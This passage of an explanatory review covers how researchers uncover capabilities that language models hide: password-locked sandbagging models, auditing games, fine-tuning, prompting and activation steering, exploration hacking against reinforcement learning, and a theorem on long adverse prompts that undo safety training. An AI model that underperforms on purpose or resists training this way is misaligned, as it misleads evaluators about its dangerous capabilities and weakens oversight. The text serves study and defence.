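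The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU. The locked models had about seven billion weights. The researchers then fine-tuned them on correct answers, without the password, for many passes over the data.

On the three tasks with longer answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so four MMLU demonstrations provide at most eight bits.

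The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their performance with the password. On code explanations, even correct reference answers left a large gap. The gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. Testers won't normally have such demonstrations, especially if the hidden capability exceeds what people can do.

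Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others too. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although results varied more on MMLU.

### When there are only scores to learn from

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognize a good answer but can't write one. In one method, they sampled 640 answers, fine-tuned the model on the 64 best, and repeated this up to 50 times. In another, they repeatedly trained the model to prefer the better of two of its own answers.

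Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations. They did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that rarely solves math problems. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak answers, reinforcement learning had nothing useful to reinforce, much as happened early in Tiwari and colleagues' graph task.

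A model could exploit this by consistently avoiding good answers during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), one model trained to underperform kept its scores low for over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, while another improved from 25% to over 50% on multiple-choice biology questions.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that supervised training on a few medium-quality demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, often gave good results in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

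Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides a capability for other reasons. Their lock is a simple rule added by fine-tuning, and the researchers trained the hidden skill specifically. In a small experiment with 18-million-weight transformers, models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards. The researchers also warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they made no special effort to design locks that resist it.

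### Prompting against fine-tuning on locked models

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test of prompting. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another had to find out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges, where the trigger was an unusual indentation in the description of its tools.

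At first the testers could read transcripts, examine activations and change the prompt, but couldn't train the models. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. Cedar improved less than two honest eight-billion-parameter models did, and the testers concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit for deployment. They classified one of the five correctly.

The testers were then allowed to fine-tune, and they trained most of the models, each time for many passes on a single correct transcript from Claude Opus, a stronger model. On every task where they tried this, Cedar performed better than it did with the password. The testers ran out of time before training one of the honest models at all, or Oak on the security challenges. A later experiment raised Oak's accuracy on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

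The password improved Oak's accuracy by only 13 points, so fine-tuning did more than remove the lock. Fine-tuning also raised an honest model's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The testers still misjudged three of the five models, partly because a large improvement after training doesn't show that a model was hiding anything. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes in general between fine-tuning that elicits a capability and fine-tuning that teaches one. This distinction matters less to a tester who only wants to know how capable a model could become than to one who wants to catch a sandbagger.

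Training on other tasks unlocked Cedar but not Oak. This differs from Greenblatt and colleagues' result across subjects, probably because their models were locked on all the subjects, while Oak had no lock on the other tasks for training to weaken. A tester who trains only on safe, easy-to-mark tasks could miss a lock on a dangerous task.

Fine-tuning doesn't always recover hidden capabilities better than prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared five worked examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on correct answers. Some of the models were instructed to answer wrongly, and others were locked with a password. Some locked models, called circuit-broken, had further training that changed their internal activations when the password was absent, to make the lock harder to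 remove.

| Model | How it was made to underperform | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Instruction | 15.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 73.0% | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction | 51.3% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction | 20.0% | 74.5% | Not reported |
| Mistral, base | Password | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
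| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Password | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Mistral, base | Password and circuit breaking | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Password and circuit breaking | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

The first four rows are MMLU scores. Deleting the instruction would obviously improve the prompt, so the experiment measures whether examples can override the instruction. They did on Qwen3-32B, raising accuracy from 27.3% to 73.0%, but on Mistral-24B they lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 15.6%.

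Fine-tuning used only four demonstrations in those rows, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds on the same kind of question. The results also varied widely. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. More data might therefore have changed the ranking on that model.

The two password rows are the clearest cases where prompting did better. But Niyigaba and colleagues also trained small changes to selected attention heads, using as many demonstrations as the other training methods, and got 52.3% and 51.6% on those models. So some weight changes recover much of the capability, and ordinary fine-tuning on those examples didn't produce them.

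Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed activations instead of weights. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, they found a direction in which activations with the password differed from those without it. Moving the locked model's activations to the unlocked position along that direction recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning.

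In one small Qwen model, accuracy stayed low until the activations had moved about 60% of the way to the unlocked position, then rose sharply. If a prompt has to push activations past a similar threshold, examples could shift them without improving the model's answers. Le and colleagues didn't test this. Their method also needs a sample of the model's honest behavior, which they usually got by using the password, and it failed on a circuit-broken model. Testers who don't know how to get any honest answers would first have to find a way.

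### Behaviors that training makes rare

A password-locked model has an obvious prompt that undoes its training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety-trained models have such prompts too, if training made the unwanted behavior rare but didn't remove it. The argument uses a Bayesian mixture, like the one that Genewein and colleagues used for coins. Write the model's distribution over text as

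P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads anything. Each sentence gets a score between −1 for very bad and +1 for very good. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes first.
- The two components remain distinguishable. On text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose logarithm is on average more than β.

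Then, for any ε > 0, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The reason is the same as for the coins: each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in its favor, here by about e^β.

Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they tested. With log(1/α) = 18, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. If β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. With log(1/α) = 30, the bad component is about 160,000 times rarer, but the formula gives 6.7, so seven sentences are enough. Safety training that lowers α therefore increases the required prompt length only logarithmically in 1/α.

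Training could also change β. For the two behaviors tested, the estimated β was about five times higher in a Llama 2 model after safety training than before it. This suggests that training may make a behavior both rarer and easier to single out, though Wolf and colleagues only conjecture this. Starting the context with an instruction to behave well doesn't remove the problem. Under further assumptions, the sufficient length grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

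In their experiments, longer adverse text weakened the alignment of Llama 2 13B Chat after roughly the number of sentences the theory predicted. The behaviors tested included agreeableness, a personality trait. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so the researchers substituted a fine-tuned version of the same model. The chat model's output distribution moved toward that of the fine-tuned version as both received more of the same text. This is some evidence that a context can imitate a fine-tuned behavior, but the fine-tuned model was also given the long context instead of a fresh input.

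### Objections to the theorem

The first step of the argument is valid because any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others. The assumptions about the components are much stronger. One is that the bad component keeps behaving badly after every possible text. The softmax gives every sentence some probability, but a small chance of one bad sentence doesn't imply that such a component exists. The assumption fails if the bad component's output becomes polite when the conversation changes.

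The third assumption requires evidence to keep accumulating. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version, in which the difference between the components shrinks slowly, also works but needs different prompt lengths. Some models appear to discount old evidence, as in the coin-flip experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. If the same happens with behavior, a longer prompt may stop helping.

Password-locked models show why the kind of evidence in a prompt matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU model to answer badly even when the prompt contained a correctly answered question. In the terms of the theorem, a correct example was therefore hardly evidence for the component that answers well, and a tester who supplied only such examples could have accumulated almost no evidence for it. A very short prompt, the password, did work because it was overwhelming evidence for that component.

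The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. It concerns the score of the next sentence, on a scale that assumes every sentence has a true score. It does not show whether the model knows how to do something dangerous, since a badly behaved component may also be incompetent. It applies to a language model on its own and leaves out the other software that a company hosting the model can use to check inputs and outputs.

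### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

The simplest test is to give the released model a set of tasks and try several prompts. If the model refuses, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task. A developer can avoid this by testing a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports using a helpful-only version in an evaluation of autonomous influence campaigns.

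Making a model helpful-only doesn't stop it from sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained their models not to refuse, refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model recovered any hidden performance, and scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies had more success with training data closer to the test tasks. A test may therefore need to recover hidden capabilities as well as remove refusals.

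Safeguards outside the training can hide a capability just as refusals can. Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, which is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A low score from Fable 5 in those areas would show that the model is hard to misuse with its safeguards in place, but would be little evidence of what the model itself can do.

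Fine-tuning gives the strongest of these tests when good training data exists. Before the release of gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that the resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level of risk in both areas.

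The quality of the training still matters. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their result with Llama-7B suggests that such training can leave part of a stronger model's ability hidden. Taylor and colleagues add that another model's demonstrations may disrupt how a reasoning model thinks, and that nobody may be able to write a good demonstration for open-ended research.

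The choice of elicitation method matters most when a developer wants to say that a model is below a capability threshold. It matters little once a test succeeds, because the model has the capability whether prompting or fine-tuning brought it out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, one way to meet that threshold is to find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, without human help. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections.

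### Hosted models and open weights

Users of a hosted model usually control only the context, so prompting the released system is a realistic test of what they can do, though it can't cover every context they might send. If the model does badly at a task when prompted and also after good fine-tuning, a developer has better reason to think that no prompt would succeed. But this is not a guarantee. Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models did better with five examples in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning, so a careful test would use both prompting and fine-tuning.

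Tests that alter a model's weights or activations can also help predict the effect of unfamiliar prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some of these tests correlates with the success of prompts the researchers had held back. These tests are therefore useful even for a model that outsiders can't fine-tune. If outsiders can fine-tune the model through the developer's service, or if someone steals its weights, testing only with prompts misses much of what they could do.

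If someone finds a dangerous prompt after release, a host can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. Tests with the safeguards in place are therefore useful for judging the whole system, as long as the developer doesn't treat them as measurements of the model's capability.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filters and train away the refusals, and the developer can't take the copies back. A low score from prompting alone therefore gives very little assurance of safety. A helpful-only test covers someone who removes the refusals, but not someone who then teaches the model new skills, so the developer also needs to test the model after fine-tuning it on the dangerous tasks.

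Even that gives an estimate rather than an upper limit, because Wallace and colleagues' result depends on the data, tools and training methods they used in 2025. Someone with better ones could get more from the same weights years later.
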